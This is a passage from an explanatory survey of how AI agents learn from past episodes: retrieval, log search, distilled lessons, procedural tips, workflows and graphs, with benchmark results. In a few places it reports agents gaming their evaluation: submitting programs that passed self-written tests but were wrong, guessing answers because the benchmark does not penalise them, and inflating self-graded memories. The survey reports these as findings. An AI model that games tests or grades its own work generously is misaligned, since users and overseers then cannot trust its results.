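|---|---|---|
| Fixed store of correct examples | 16.9 | 40.5 |
| Everything admitted | 13.0 | 32.5 |
| Filtered by a language model | 31.4 | 37.0 |
| Filtered against correct answers | 38.9 | 50.9 |

For the medical and driving agents, adding every new episode to memory worked worse than adding none. Filtering episodes with a language model worked better than adding none for the medical agent, but not for the driving agent. The strictest filter did best for both, but it simulates a careful human reviewer by using the correct answers, which an agent in actual use rarely has. A third agent, which identified network attacks, scored between 60% and 63% under all four policies.

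Errors also accumulated, because flawed outputs were stored as examples and contributed to new flawed outputs, which were stored in turn. For the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues reran each policy with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's outputs with correct ones. The gap between the real store and the corrected one grew over time, except under the strictest filter.

A correct episode can still be a poor example for a new task. A request for what the user's flatmates have paid *her* this year would look almost identical to the original payments request but would need the opposite set of transactions. Xiong and colleagues found stored records like this, which closely resembled new tasks but were little use as examples for them.

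Showing a model more episodes does not reliably improve its results. When Ferraz and colleagues gave the untrained Ministral episodes from hard ScienceWorld tasks, its success rate on such tasks fell from 18.0% with one episode to 15.4% with two and 13.0% with four. They suggest that extra episodes can conflict or make the input too long for the model to use well.

### Letting the agent search its own logs

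A system can keep every transcript in a log and let the agent search it, instead of choosing examples for the agent. The search tool may be as simple as grep, a standard program that finds lines of text matching a pattern. People who build agents disagree about whether a searchable log helps.

The software developer theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, reports "zero performance benefit" on software engineering tasks from letting agents search past transcripts, after many months of testing with and without it. However, the agents already had detailed documentation and descriptions of earlier code changes, much of it written by agents. These usually included whatever was valuable in a transcript, so searches mostly returned what the agent had chosen to leave out. The negative result is more credible because theahura's company had built a product around stored transcripts, though the company now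 sells other agent tools. The post includes no scores or number of tasks.

*The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) reports nearly the opposite. Agents that could search and run database queries over their own event logs matched or beat specialised memory systems "in all major memory benchmarks", and did better as the underlying model improved. Kumar argues that other systems compress experience before anyone knows what a future task will need, whereas an agent searching a log can decide what it needs when the task arrives. Kumar writes for Hatchery, a vendor that proposes a memory design built on such logs, so the company has a commercial interest in the result.

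The two reports could both be right, since they measure different things. theahura asked whether agents did their work better, while memory benchmarks such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval test recall. An agent may be able to find almost anything in its log but rarely need it.

University researchers have found that searching logs works well for recall. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) gave an agent a plain-text log of its complete history and a tool to search it. The agent scored 95–97% on a benchmark called ContextBench, where methods that discarded information scored at most 21%. However, they had trained the model to use the log, and they focused on long jobs that overflow the context window, which is closer to compaction than to learning across sessions. In the best system on LongMemEval-V2, a coding agent also searched files of past records.

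In a broader test, Chen and colleagues compared eight memory systems with DCI-Lite, an agent that uses grep and reads the raw text. DCI-Lite had the best average rank across all their benchmarks, but only narrowly. Giving the model the whole history came second, and it beat DCI-Lite on LoCoMo (61.5% to 45.0%) and on two of the three sets of questions about agent trajectories. DCI-Lite had its clearest advantage on HotpotQA, where the documents did not all fit in the context window. It scored 87.5% there, against 58.0% for filling the window with as much text as possible.

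The tests also included three kinds of live task, on which log search had no clear advantage. On ALFWorld it scored 41.7%, compared with 46.7% for the agent given its full history. On a shopping task the two were within a point of each other. On travel planning log search was six points ahead, but HippoRAG did equally well.

These results support Kumar's view on recall, at least for histories too long to read in full, but give little reason to expect agents to do better work. None of the live tasks involved software engineering, so the results do not directly test theahura's finding. A direct test would give coding agents the same tasks with and without transcript search, on some projects with good documentation and some with almost none. If theahura's explanation is right, transcript search should help only on the poorly documented projects.

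## Distilling episodes into lessons

An agent that retrieves a whole episode has to work out during the new task what it can learn from the old one. Distillation extracts the lessons in advance. After an attempt, a language model, usually the one that did the task, reads the trajectory and writes a lesson, which is a general statement about what works, what fails or how an environment behaves. The agent can then use the lesson in later tasks without the transcript.

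### The anatomy of a lesson

The payments episode would go through four steps.

1. Judge the outcome. Here the user does it, by objecting to the first total. Without her, a model would have to judge from the transcript alone.
2. Compare attempts. The agent read one page and got the total wrong, then read four and got it right. The app, the question and the arithmetic stayed the same, so the number of pages is the likely cause. With only one attempt to look at, the model has to guess which step mattered.
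3. Write the lesson, leaving out the names, dates and amounts that belong to this episode.
4. Attach the conditions under which the lesson holds, such as the app, the kind of request and the facts it relies on.

A good lesson might read:

> When a question needs every item in a list from the payments app, request pages until one comes back empty. The app returns 20 transactions at a time and gives no sign that more exist. A question about one transaction already on the screen does not need this.

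A bad one might read:

> Keep requesting pages until one has fewer than 20 items.

The bad lesson works in the payments app, where the 63 transactions arrive as 20, 20, 20 and 3. But it works only because this app's pages hold 20 items, a condition the lesson leaves out. In an app with five items a page, the agent would see fewer than 20 items and stop after the first page.

A lesson can recur often and still be wrong. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a memory system that IBM uses in its own products. Many episodes had independently produced a rule to keep fetching pages until one held fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it stopped too early and failed a task that it had passed without memory. The researchers rewrote the rule by hand so that the agent sets the page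 limit itself and continues until a page is empty. The agent then passed the task again.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tested each new lesson on the original episode, on new cases of the same pattern, on cases that only looked similar, and on tasks the agent had already solved. Lessons often helped with new cases of the same pattern but did harm in the look-alike cases. Broad, underspecified lessons did more harm than specific ones, both in the look-alike cases and on the tasks already solved.

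### Reflexion: a critique between retries

The best-known early design, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), produces lessons for one task at a time. An agent attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the trajectory and writes a critique of what went wrong. The agent then tries the task again with its latest critiques, usually one to three, in the context window.

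In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found the mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stood, but then went to desk 2 to look for a lamp and failed. In its critique, the agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first, and its next attempt succeeded. The advice about desk 1 is useless in any other room, but in Reflexion it only had to help with the retry.

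With GPT-3 as the model, the agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of retries. An agent that retried without critiques stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, Shinn and colleagues found that an agent given both the critique and the transcript of its last attempt did 8 percentage points better than one given only the transcript. However, these agents got automatic feedback after each try on whether their answer was correct, which an agent in ordinary use would rarely have.

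On programming tasks, Reflexion's results depended heavily on the evaluator, which was a set of tests the agent wrote itself. The agent submitted a program once it passed these tests. Reflexion raised the success rate from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. Most of this difference is due to the tests being less reliable on MBPP, where 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. When a wrong program passes, the agent submits it without writing a critique.

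In a smaller trial on 50 hard Rust programming problems, the agent did worse with critiques alone than with no critiques. It solved 60% of the problems in one try, 52% with critiques alone, and 68% with critiques and tests. Without tests, the agent had no way to check whether a program was already right, so it kept editing and broke working code.

Reflexion also made little difference on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent was not improving and its critiques were unhelpful. They suggest that the agent needed to try very different searches and that reflecting on a failed search did not lead it to one that worked.

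### ExpeL: lessons for other tasks

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses Reflexion to gather material for lessons that apply across tasks. The agent works through a set of training tasks, retrying those it fails, and stores every attempt. A language model then compares a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task to look for the difference that mattered. It also reads batches of successes from different tasks to look for what they have in common.

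After each batch, the model edits a numbered list of lessons with four operations:

- ADD puts a new lesson on the list with a count of two.
- EDIT rewrites a lesson and raises its count by one.
- UPVOTE leaves the wording alone and raises the count by one.
- DOWNVOTE lowers the count by one.

The system removes a lesson when its count reaches zero. Two downvotes therefore remove a new lesson unless another batch supports it first. Zhao and colleagues chose this rule because even successful attempts can contain poor decisions and produce misleading lessons. Two later systems, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE, also keep a growing body of advice that a model revises.

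At test time, the agent gets one attempt at each new task. Its context window holds the full list of lessons and the past successes most similar to the task. Zhao and colleagues tested the lessons and the past successes separately, using GPT-3.5 to do the tasks and GPT-4 to write the lessons.

| Success rate (%) | HotpotQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 28 | 40 |
| Past successes only | 31 | 55 |
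| Lessons only | 36 | 50 |
| Both | 39 | 59 |

Lessons helped more than whole episodes on HotpotQA, but the reverse was true on ALFWorld. According to Zhao and colleagues, HotpotQA calls for general habits of analysis, whereas ALFWorld depends on particular sequences of actions that the agent can copy. With both kinds of memory, the agent completed 59% of ALFWorld tasks in one attempt, compared with 54% for Reflexion after three retries.

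One ALFWorld lesson was to consider an item's typical use when looking for it. An agent without the lesson searched drawers and cabinets for a pan and ran out of time, while the agent with it went straight to the stove. On HotpotQA, one lesson was that the answer might already be among the agent's observations. The agent then began giving its most probable answer instead of "Unknown". Guessing carries no penalty on a benchmark that scores a wrong answer the same as no answer, but a user might well prefer "Unknown".

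The quality of the lessons depended on who wrote them and what they were based on. On HotpotQA, the full system scored 39% with GPT-4's lessons. It scored 32% with GPT-3.5's lessons, and the same with lessons the researchers wrote by hand after studying the agent's mistakes. When GPT-4 also read the agent's Reflexion critiques, the score fell to 29%, about the same as the plain agent. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some critiques contained invented explanations that ended up in the lessons. Comparing a failure with a success appears to produce better lessons than relying on the agent's own explanation of its failure.

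Some lessons carried over to another benchmark. The researchers had GPT-4 adapt the HotpotQA lessons to FEVER, where an agent uses the same Wikipedia tool to check factual claims. The success rate rose from 63% to 70%, but only to 65% when GPT-4 adapted the lessons without examples from FEVER.

### ReasoningBank: lessons without an answer key

ExpeL learned from training tasks on which the environment reported success or failure. The system in *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) instead starts with an empty store and learns as it works through a stream of tasks, without an answer key.

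After each task, the agent's own model reads the request, the trajectory and the final state of the web page, and labels the attempt a success or a failure. The system then asks the model to explain why a successful attempt worked and extract strategies from it, or to explain what went wrong in a failed one and how to prevent it. Either way, the model writes up to three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The system adds them to the store without merging or deleting anything. For a new task, it finds the most similar past task and puts that task's items in the context window.

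Ouyang and colleagues compared ReasoningBank with an agent that had no memory and with Synapse, an earlier method that stores successful trajectories. They used 684 tasks from WebArena, a set of working copies of websites including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that an agent must fix. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets.

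| | No memory | Stored trajectories | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% (9.7) | 42.1% (9.2) | 48.8% (8.3) |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% (8.8) | 47.7% (8.5) | 53.9% (7.4) |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% (8.0) | 42.6% (7.9) | 46.3% (7.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% (30.3) | 35.4% (30.7) | 38.8% (27.5) |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% (21.1) | 53.4% (21.0) | 57.4% (19.8) |

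ReasoningBank was ahead in every row and usually took fewer steps. On the shopping site, successful attempts became 2.1 steps shorter and failed ones 1.4 steps shorter, so the saving did not come mainly from giving up sooner. Judging the attempts and writing the lessons took extra processing. The shorter attempts offset about two-fifths of it, and total tokens per task rose by about 4%.

Stored trajectories may have done poorly partly because the agent saw only one past task at a time. The systems built by Ferraz et al. and Sarukkai et al. got much larger gains from whole episodes by showing the agent several good ones. ReasoningBank itself, however, worked best with lessons from one past task. Its success rate on the shopping tasks fell from 49.7% with lessons from one task to 44.4% with lessons from four.

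A third benchmark, Mind2Web, tests whether an agent picks the right action at each step on a wide range of websites. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReasoningBank raised the share of correct steps on unfamiliar kinds of site from 31.9% to 36.6%. The agent got every step right in under 2% of those tasks, with or without memory.

In *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents*, Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026) also compared lessons with raw trajectories and found that the better choice depended on the task. Lessons did better on WebShop and on fixing software, where trajectories are full of irrelevant page text and tool output. Raw trajectories did slightly better on mathematics, where they are mostly reasoning.

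Newer models can still benefit from lessons. In Jayaram and colleagues' tests on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and payments, a full set of lessons raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 79.8% to 89.3% and GPT-5.5 from 92.3% to 95.2%, while GLM-5 stayed at 87.5%. The study used the benchmark's own scoring to determine which attempts had succeeded, so its lessons rested on better evidence than ReasoningBank's.

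### What failures add

Ouyang and colleagues measured how much lessons from failures help, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 187 shopping tasks. The agent solved 73 tasks (39.0%) without memory, 87 (46.5%) with lessons from successes only, and 93 (49.7%) with lessons from successes and failures. Lessons from successes therefore account for 14 of the 20 extra tasks and lessons from failures for six, a gain small enough that the test is worth repeating.

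Methods that store something other than lessons benefited less from the same failures. Synapse rose from 40.6% to 41.7%, and a method that stores workflows fell from 44.4% to 42.2%. A failed trajectory has to be interpreted before an agent can use it, and a lesson can record that interpretation.

### Several attempts at the same task

ExpeL could compare attempts because its agent retried failed training tasks. ReasoningBank normally gets one attempt per task, so Ouyang and colleagues added memory-aware test-time scaling (MaTTS), which spends more computation on a task when it arrives, instead of on training. In its parallel form, the agent makes up to five separate attempts. The model then compares them, looks for what the better ones share, and writes up to five memory items. In its sequential form, the agent repeatedly rechecks a single attempt, and its notes and corrections become material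 for lessons.

On the shopping tasks, an agent with ReasoningBank succeeded 49.7% of the time with a single attempt, and 55.1% when a model picked the best of five parallel attempts. Without memory, the rates were 39.0% and 42.2%. Most of the gain from 39.0% to 55.1% came from having lessons, though extra attempts raised the success rate more for an agent that had them.

Some of the gain seems to come from the comparison itself. When the model wrote lessons from each of the five attempts separately, the agent reached 52.4%, which is 2.7 points (five tasks) lower than when the model compared them. Comparing also makes the lessons depend less on how any single attempt is judged. For example, if two attempts return different totals, at least one must be wrong, even if each looks fine alone.

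### When the judge is wrong

On the shopping tasks, the verdict of ReasoningBank's judge matched the true outcome only 72.7% of the time. For more than a quarter of the episodes, the model therefore got the wrong instruction and had to explain why a failed attempt had worked or find the fault in a successful one.

To test how much the judge's errors mattered, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the judge with simulated ones that gave the correct verdict a fixed percentage of the time and the opposite verdict otherwise. Success rates were similar for judges between 70% and 90% accurate, and highest for a perfect judge. They conclude that the method tolerates some wrong verdicts.

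The conclusion is sound for random errors, but real judges make systematic ones. In the payments example, nothing in the first attempt looks wrong, so a judge would probably approve it every time, and ten such episodes could yield ten lessons in favour of reading one page. Randomly reversed verdicts would not all support the same lesson. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) cites earlier findings that fit this worry, namely that model judges often accept failed attempts at web tasks and struggle to locate errors in long records.

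*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) formalises the problem. If an agent gives stored episode $i$ the grade $r_i$ and the episode's true value is $U_i$, the agent's bias is $b_i = r_i - U_i$. A second judge gives the episode the score $V_i$, with error $\nu_i = V_i - U_i$. To correct the memory, the second judge needs scores that follow the true values and errors that are unrelated to the agent's bias. In the paper's tests, more capable judges gave scores that followed the true values more closely, but they still shared many of the agent's errors. Running a program or looking up evidence is more promising, because these checks fail for different reasons.

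On BIRD, a benchmark in which an agent writes database queries, the agent got 52.4% right without memory and 54.0% with a memory of episodes it had graded itself. Accuracy rose to 56.9% when a method lowered the grades of suspect episodes without using the correct answers. Self-graded memory therefore gave little more than a third of the gain achieved with the adjusted grades. The memory held whole episodes, so these results are only indirect evidence about lessons.

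### When luck gets the credit

Even a correct verdict can mislead, because luck can make a good decision fail or a bad one succeed. When the market rises, for example, most purchases make money, so whatever lessons the agent used appear to have worked. *MemTrial* (2026) found that credit based on outcomes followed the market rather than the value of the lesson. On two investment benchmarks, every agent it tested that learned from experience did worse than dividing the money equally among the assets.

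*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) isolated the effect with 256 invented office tasks. Each task had two tools, one that had worked in 80–93% of past runs and another that had worked in 50–70%. A scripted agent used one of them, and the experimental design determined whether it succeeded. A model then wrote a lesson using a lightly adapted version of ReasoningBank's released instructions. In a new session, the same model saw that lesson, the result of the last run and the full record of both tools, then chose a tool for the next run.

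Across 11 recent models, lessons from unlucky failures led to worse choices, while lessons from lucky successes had almost no effect. After the better tool had failed by chance, the models switched to the worse one in 11.6% of cases if they had the lesson from that failure, and in 0.4% if they had an irrelevant note instead. After the worse tool had succeeded by luck, they chose it in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% without. This is only partly reassuring, because each model could see from the record which tool was better, and an investment agent has no such record.

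Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases after an unlucky failure, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. One of Opus's lessons described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". In several examples from other models, the lesson reasonably recommended changing tools after an error within a run, but the model then applied it at the start of the next run, before any error had occurred in that run.

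Nakayashiki suggests that the failure instruction may be part of the cause, because it assumes that the agent did something wrong. Telling the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time reduced the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one instruction for all outcomes, with the option to recommend no change, reduced it to 3.1%. These remedies could also make the writer miss tools that have really broken. The experiment did not test this, because none of its failures meant that a tool had really broken, so a writer that always recommended no change would have done well.

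A mistaken lesson can also prevent the agent from discovering the mistake. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, describe an agent whose calls to an API time out a few times. It stores the lesson "avoid API X", never calls the API again, and so never learns that the fault was temporary. Their system keeps several explanations with a probability for each. When new evidence of strength $\Delta$ supports an explanation with probability $p$, the new probability is

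$$p' = \min\big(1 - (1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\big)$$

If the explanation "the service is temporarily overloaded" has a probability of 0.5 and new evidence for it has a strength of 0.4, the probability rises to 0.7. The cap of 0.99 keeps the agent from treating any explanation as certain. The agent also sees the rival explanations, which gives it a reason to try the API again.

Deleting a bad lesson may not be enough if the system also keeps old trajectories. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can infer the lesson again from trajectories in which the agent followed it.

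### When the lesson is too vague

A lesson can be true but too vague to act on. "Be thorough when retrieving data" fits the payments episode, but an agent that believes it has already seen all the transactions will think it has been thorough.

*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) describes two examples from board games. In one, the agent kept running out of legal moves and having to pass. It correctly identified the problem in its reflections but not the earlier moves that had caused it, so it kept playing them. In the other, the agent had stored sound principles about walls and shortest paths, yet it faced a similar emergency in the next game. These lessons did not connect the principle to a decision the agent would face, though getting an agent to follow even a well-written lesson is a separate problem.

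The instructions for writing lessons can encourage vagueness. ExpeL's prompt asked for rules that were "GENERAL and HIGH LEVEL", and the prompt printed in the ReasoningBank paper told the model not to mention specific websites. Both were meant to make lessons useful beyond one episode, but a lesson may be true only on a particular website and so need to name it. ReasoningBank's released code, which Nakayashiki compared with the paper, still excludes product names but favours concrete procedures over abstract principles. It also requires each item's description to say when to use the item and when not to.

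## Turning episodes into procedural tips and workflows

A lesson is general, whereas a procedural tip is an instruction for a particular point in a task. For example, an agent that has only the lesson that the payments app returns 20 transactions at a time must still notice when this matters and work out what to do. A workflow lists all the steps of a kind of task in order, with blanks for the details that vary.

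Papers use these terms loosely. The usual umbrella term is "procedural memory", which in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) covers workflows, decision rules and skills. *Learning to Remember* (2026) also applies it to ReasoningBank, whose entries are mostly general strategies. Many memory entries consist of a fact about the environment followed by an instruction.

### One episode in two forms

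The payments episode could become this tip:

> Before you add up, count or compare transactions in the payments app, request pages until one comes back empty.

It could also become this workflow, with the blanks in braces:

> Total paid to {people} during {period}
> 1. Find the names that {people} use in the app.
> 2. Request the first page of transactions for {period}.
> 3. Keep requesting the next page until one comes back empty.
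> 4. Keep only payments from the user to {people}.
> 5. Add up the amounts and report the total.

When the user later asks about her rent, the agent can fill in the workflow with her landlord and "since January". The workflow covers every step of the task, but it works only for questions about totals. The tip covers a single decision, but it also helps when she asks for her largest payment or how many taxi rides she took.

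### Routines that recur across tasks

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early system for writing workflows automatically. A language model reads successful attempts at web tasks and extracts recurring routines. For example, if the task were to buy dry cat food on Amazon and have it delivered, the model would store the smaller routine of searching for a product, with the placeholder `{product-name}` instead of "dry cat food". Each step of a workflow contains a description of the current page, the agent's reasoning, and an action in code, such as a click.

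The agent can build workflows on top of earlier ones. On a map site, it first learned to find a place by its name. When a later task required a zip code, the agent reused those steps, added new ones and stored the longer routine. It did this without an answer key. A language model evaluated each attempt, and only the apparent successes became workflows.

GPT-4 solved 35.5% of the 812 WebArena tasks with workflows. Without them, but with pages shown in the same format, it solved 15.0% and took two more steps per task on average. An agent with 14 workflows written by people solved 33.0%. Many WebArena tasks share a template, which makes routines easy to reuse. On a subset with one task per template, workflows still raised success from 20.5% to 33.2%, a smaller gain than on the full set.

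Most of the improvement came from having past action sequences at all, rather than from replacing their specifics with blanks. Wang and colleagues also tried a simple rule that removed duplicate action sequences and invalid actions but kept the specifics. It scored 35.6% on WebArena. On Mind2Web, it got 43.4% of steps right, compared with 45.1% for workflows written by the language model.

### Full steps, a script, or both

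Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared the two levels of detail directly in *Memp*. They stored successful attempts at training tasks either as full step-by-step records or as scripts, which are short abstract summaries of how such a task goes. A third version gave the agent both. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld's test tasks.

| Success rate (%) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-72B |
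|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 42.1 | 35.0 | 41.3 |
| Script only | 56.4 | 53.6 | 61.9 |
| Full steps only | 74.3 | 71.8 | 69.6 |
| Both | 77.9 | 74.7 | 77.2 |

In Fang and colleagues' results, all three models did worse on the test tasks than on the development tasks when they used scripts, but better when they used full steps. This suggests that full steps generalise better to new tasks, although Fang and colleagues conclude that scripts do.

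Memory had mixed effects on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans a trip under many requirements. With both forms of memory, GPT-4o's score for common-sense requirements rose from 71.9 to 79.9, but its score for hard constraints, such as the user's budget, fell from 12.9 to 9.8. With scripts alone, the hard-constraint score fell to 5.5. The agent may use a script to plan a typical trip and give less attention to what this traveller asked for.

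The method of choosing memories affected scores only slightly. Using full records on TravelPlanner, GPT-4o scored 74.6 for common sense with randomly chosen memories and 76.0 with memories matched by keyword. The researchers also compared three ways to update the store as the agent worked: add every attempt, add only successes, or rewrite an existing memory after the agent had used it and failed. Rewriting did best, but only by 0.7 points over the next-best method.

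### Finding the decision that mattered

In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, Fang, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM (2026) try to identify the decisions that led to an outcome and write tips only about those.

The system first sorts the agent's written reasoning into analysis, planning, checking and reflection. If a test has graded the attempt, the system uses the grade. Otherwise it infers the outcome from the agent's remarks, so it could easily miss an error that the agent never noticed. A language model then works backwards from the outcome, because a failure at step 15 may come from a decision at step 3. The model distinguishes between the immediate cause, the recent decisions that allowed it, and the root cause.

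In the payments episode, the immediate cause of the wrong total was that 43 transactions were missing. They were missing because the agent decided to start adding after one request. The root cause was that it assumed the first page was the whole list. A tip aimed at the immediate cause might be to check the arithmetic, which was correct.

The system writes three kinds of tip:

- Strategy tips come from clean successes. Before checkout, for instance, verify that the cart has items in it and that a shipping address and payment method are on file.
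- Recovery tips come from attempts that went wrong and then recovered. If checkout fails because there is no payment method, add one before trying again.
- Optimisation tips come from successes that wasted effort. Empty a shopping cart with one `empty_cart()` call instead of removing the items one at a time.

Each tip has a trigger, a list of concrete steps, a priority and sometimes an example of what not to do. It also links to the attempt it came from, so a developer can check why the system wrote it and whether the failure has stopped recurring.

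### One tip for a task, or several for its parts

The IBM researchers tried two kinds of tip. A task-level tip draws on a whole attempt. For subtask-level tips, a language model divides the attempt into phases and writes two to four tips for each. If the task is to name the artist that Spotify recommends most often, the phases might be finding the right functions, logging in, fetching the songs page by page, and counting them. A tip about fetching every page could then help with a task in the payments app, even though the two tasks have little else in common.

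Dozens of attempts will produce nearly the same tip about logging in, so the system merges duplicates. It rewrites each phase's description without names or purposes, so "Get Venmo login credentials for user alice_smith" becomes something like "Retrieve service account credentials". It then groups descriptions with similar meanings, and a language model combines the tips in each group. When two tips conflict, the one from a successful attempt takes priority.

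The tests used GPT-4.1 on AppWorld, which has two measures of success. Task goal completion is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every automatic check. Scenario goal completion is stricter. It is the share of scenarios (sets of variants of the same task, usually three) in which the agent completes every variant. The results below are for tasks that had not contributed any tips. "Similarity search" means that software chose tips whose source task or phase resembled the new task, and "model selection" means that a language model chose them.

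| | Task goals (%) | Scenario goals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 69.6 | 50.0 |
| Task-level tips, similarity search | 72.0 | 62.5 |
| Subtask-level tips, similarity search | 73.8 | 57.1 |
| Subtask-level tips, model selection | 73.2 | 64.3 |

The largest overall gain is 14.3 points on scenario goals. On the hard tasks, the same set-up raised scenario goals by 28.5 points, from 19.1% to 47.6%. The test set is small, with 168 tasks in 56 scenarios, so the overall gain amounts to eight more scenarios and six more tasks. Among the hard tasks, the agent completed ten of 21 scenarios instead of four, while solving only three more tasks. Tips mainly helped it solve all the variants of a task more often. That is valuable in a product, where a user expects a request to work every time, but Fang and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs, and the six-scenario gain on hard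 tasks could change noticeably in a second run.

Some settings made the agent perform worse than it did without memory. When the search accepted looser matches but used only the three closest tasks, task goal completion fell to 66.7% and scenario goal completion to 48.2%. Tips also lowered the agent's success rate on the easy training tasks from 100% to 94.4%.

### Adapting tips and dropping the weak ones

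*Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents ReMe, a system that rewrites tips for each new task and removes those that don't seem to help. To create the tips, the agent attempts each training task eight times. A language model then analyses the best and worst attempts, separately and side by side, and writes tips that another check screens for accuracy and usefulness. One tip, for when a user wants to buy a stock but names no price, is to look up the current price first and use it in the order. Without that tip, the agent had made up a price.

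For a new task, ReMe retrieves the five entries whose stated conditions of use best match the task. A model can then rewrite them into one piece of advice for that task. Cao and colleagues do not test the rewriting step separately, so its contribution is unknown.

They did test how much of an attempt each entry should cover. Qwen3-8B, a small model, averaged 40.3% without memory on BFCL-V3, a benchmark that requires an agent to call the right functions over several turns. It averaged 43.0% with entries that summarised whole attempts and 44.5% with entries about single key decisions. One whole-attempt entry listed five steps for checking the market, trading and cancelling an order, while the corresponding single-decision entry was the advice about the stock price.

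ReMe can also update its store during use. It removes an entry $E$ when

$$f(E) \ge \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{u(E)}{f(E)} \le \beta$$

Here $f(E)$ is the number of times the agent has retrieved the entry, and $u(E)$ is the number of those retrievals that led to a successful task. With the paper's settings, $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, an entry retrieved six times is removed if the agent succeeded in three or fewer of those tasks. The next table shows what each part of the updating process added for Qwen3-8B on BFCL-V3.

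| | Average success over four attempts (%) | At least one success in four (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 40.3 | 59.6 |
| Add entries from every new attempt | 40.8 | 62.0 |
| Add entries from successes only | 44.3 | 64.7 |
| Also reflect on failures and retry | 45.0 | 64.7 |
| Also remove low-scoring entries | 45.2 | 68.0 |

Choosing carefully which entries to add mattered most. Adding entries from every attempt cancelled nearly all the benefit of memory, probably because a model can seldom tell from a single failure what caused it. Removing entries hardly changed the average result, though it made the agent more likely to succeed at least once in four attempts.

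The removal rule is flawed because it compares each entry with a fixed threshold, regardless of how hard the tasks are. It would delete an entry that doubled the success rate on a difficult kind of task from 20% to 40%. On AppWorld, Qwen3-8B succeeded in only 24.7% of attempts even with ReMe, so a typical entry would fall below the threshold. Yet updating the store raised success there from 17.1% to 24.7%, a far larger gain than on BFCL-V3. Cao and colleagues tested the parts of the process only on BFCL-V3, so it is unclear which part produced the AppWorld gain.

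### Tips from a stronger model

Because tips are text, one model can use what another has written. When Fang, Liang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B a memory built by the much stronger GPT-4o, Qwen's task completion on TravelPlanner rose by 5% and it needed 1.6 fewer steps on average. They did not compare this with a memory Qwen had built itself, so the result shows that the memory could be transferred between models, but not that GPT-4o's greater strength made the memory more useful.

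To isolate the effect of the model that writes the entries, Cao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B do all the tasks and used models of different sizes as writers. Qwen3-8B scored 44.5% on BFCL-V3 with its own entries, 46.3% with entries by Qwen3-14B and 47.8% with entries by Qwen3-32B. ExpeL had found the same pattern two years earlier, when GPT-3.5 did better with lessons by GPT-4 than with its own. A developer could therefore pay for an expensive model to write tips once and let a cheap one use them many times. These results cover only tips passed from a stronger model to a weaker one, so whether a strong model gains anything from a weak one's tips remains open.

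### Connecting the steps in a graph

A list of separate tips does not show the order of steps. If a search finds a tip about submitting an answer but misses the one about checking it first, the agent may submit too early. *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites evidence that searching procedures by similarity of meaning loses the order of their steps.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Graphs*, store the order explicitly. Each node of the graph is an action, a reasoning step or a state of the task. An arrow from one node to another means that the second may follow the first, and the arrow can carry a condition, some guidance and a warning. In a financial simulation, an arrow from forecasting cash to requesting funds could have these notes:

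- Condition: cash will soon fall below the safety margin.
- Guidance: ask early, because the money takes months to arrive.
- Warning: do not make a second request while one is pending.

Before each step, software finds the agent's last action in the graph and retrieves everything up to two arrows ahead of it. A language model turns this part of the graph into advice for the current situation, which the agent can ignore. Between batches of training tasks, a model compares failed attempts with successful ones and proposes changes to the graph. The system keeps a change only if the score on a separate set of validation tasks does not fall, and it shows the model the rejected changes so that it does not propose them again.

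Lu and colleagues tested graphs against seven alternatives, using four recent models on six benchmarks. Graphs ranked first or tied for first in 21 of the 24 model-benchmark pairs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ALFWorld, the agent solved 86.6% of tasks without memory, 93.3% with a graph and only 67.2% with Agent Workflow Memory. On the same benchmark, workflows lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's score from 26.1% to 17.2% but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 94.8% to 99.3%. The large gains that workflows gave GPT-4 in 2024 therefore do not carry over reliably to newer models and other tasks.

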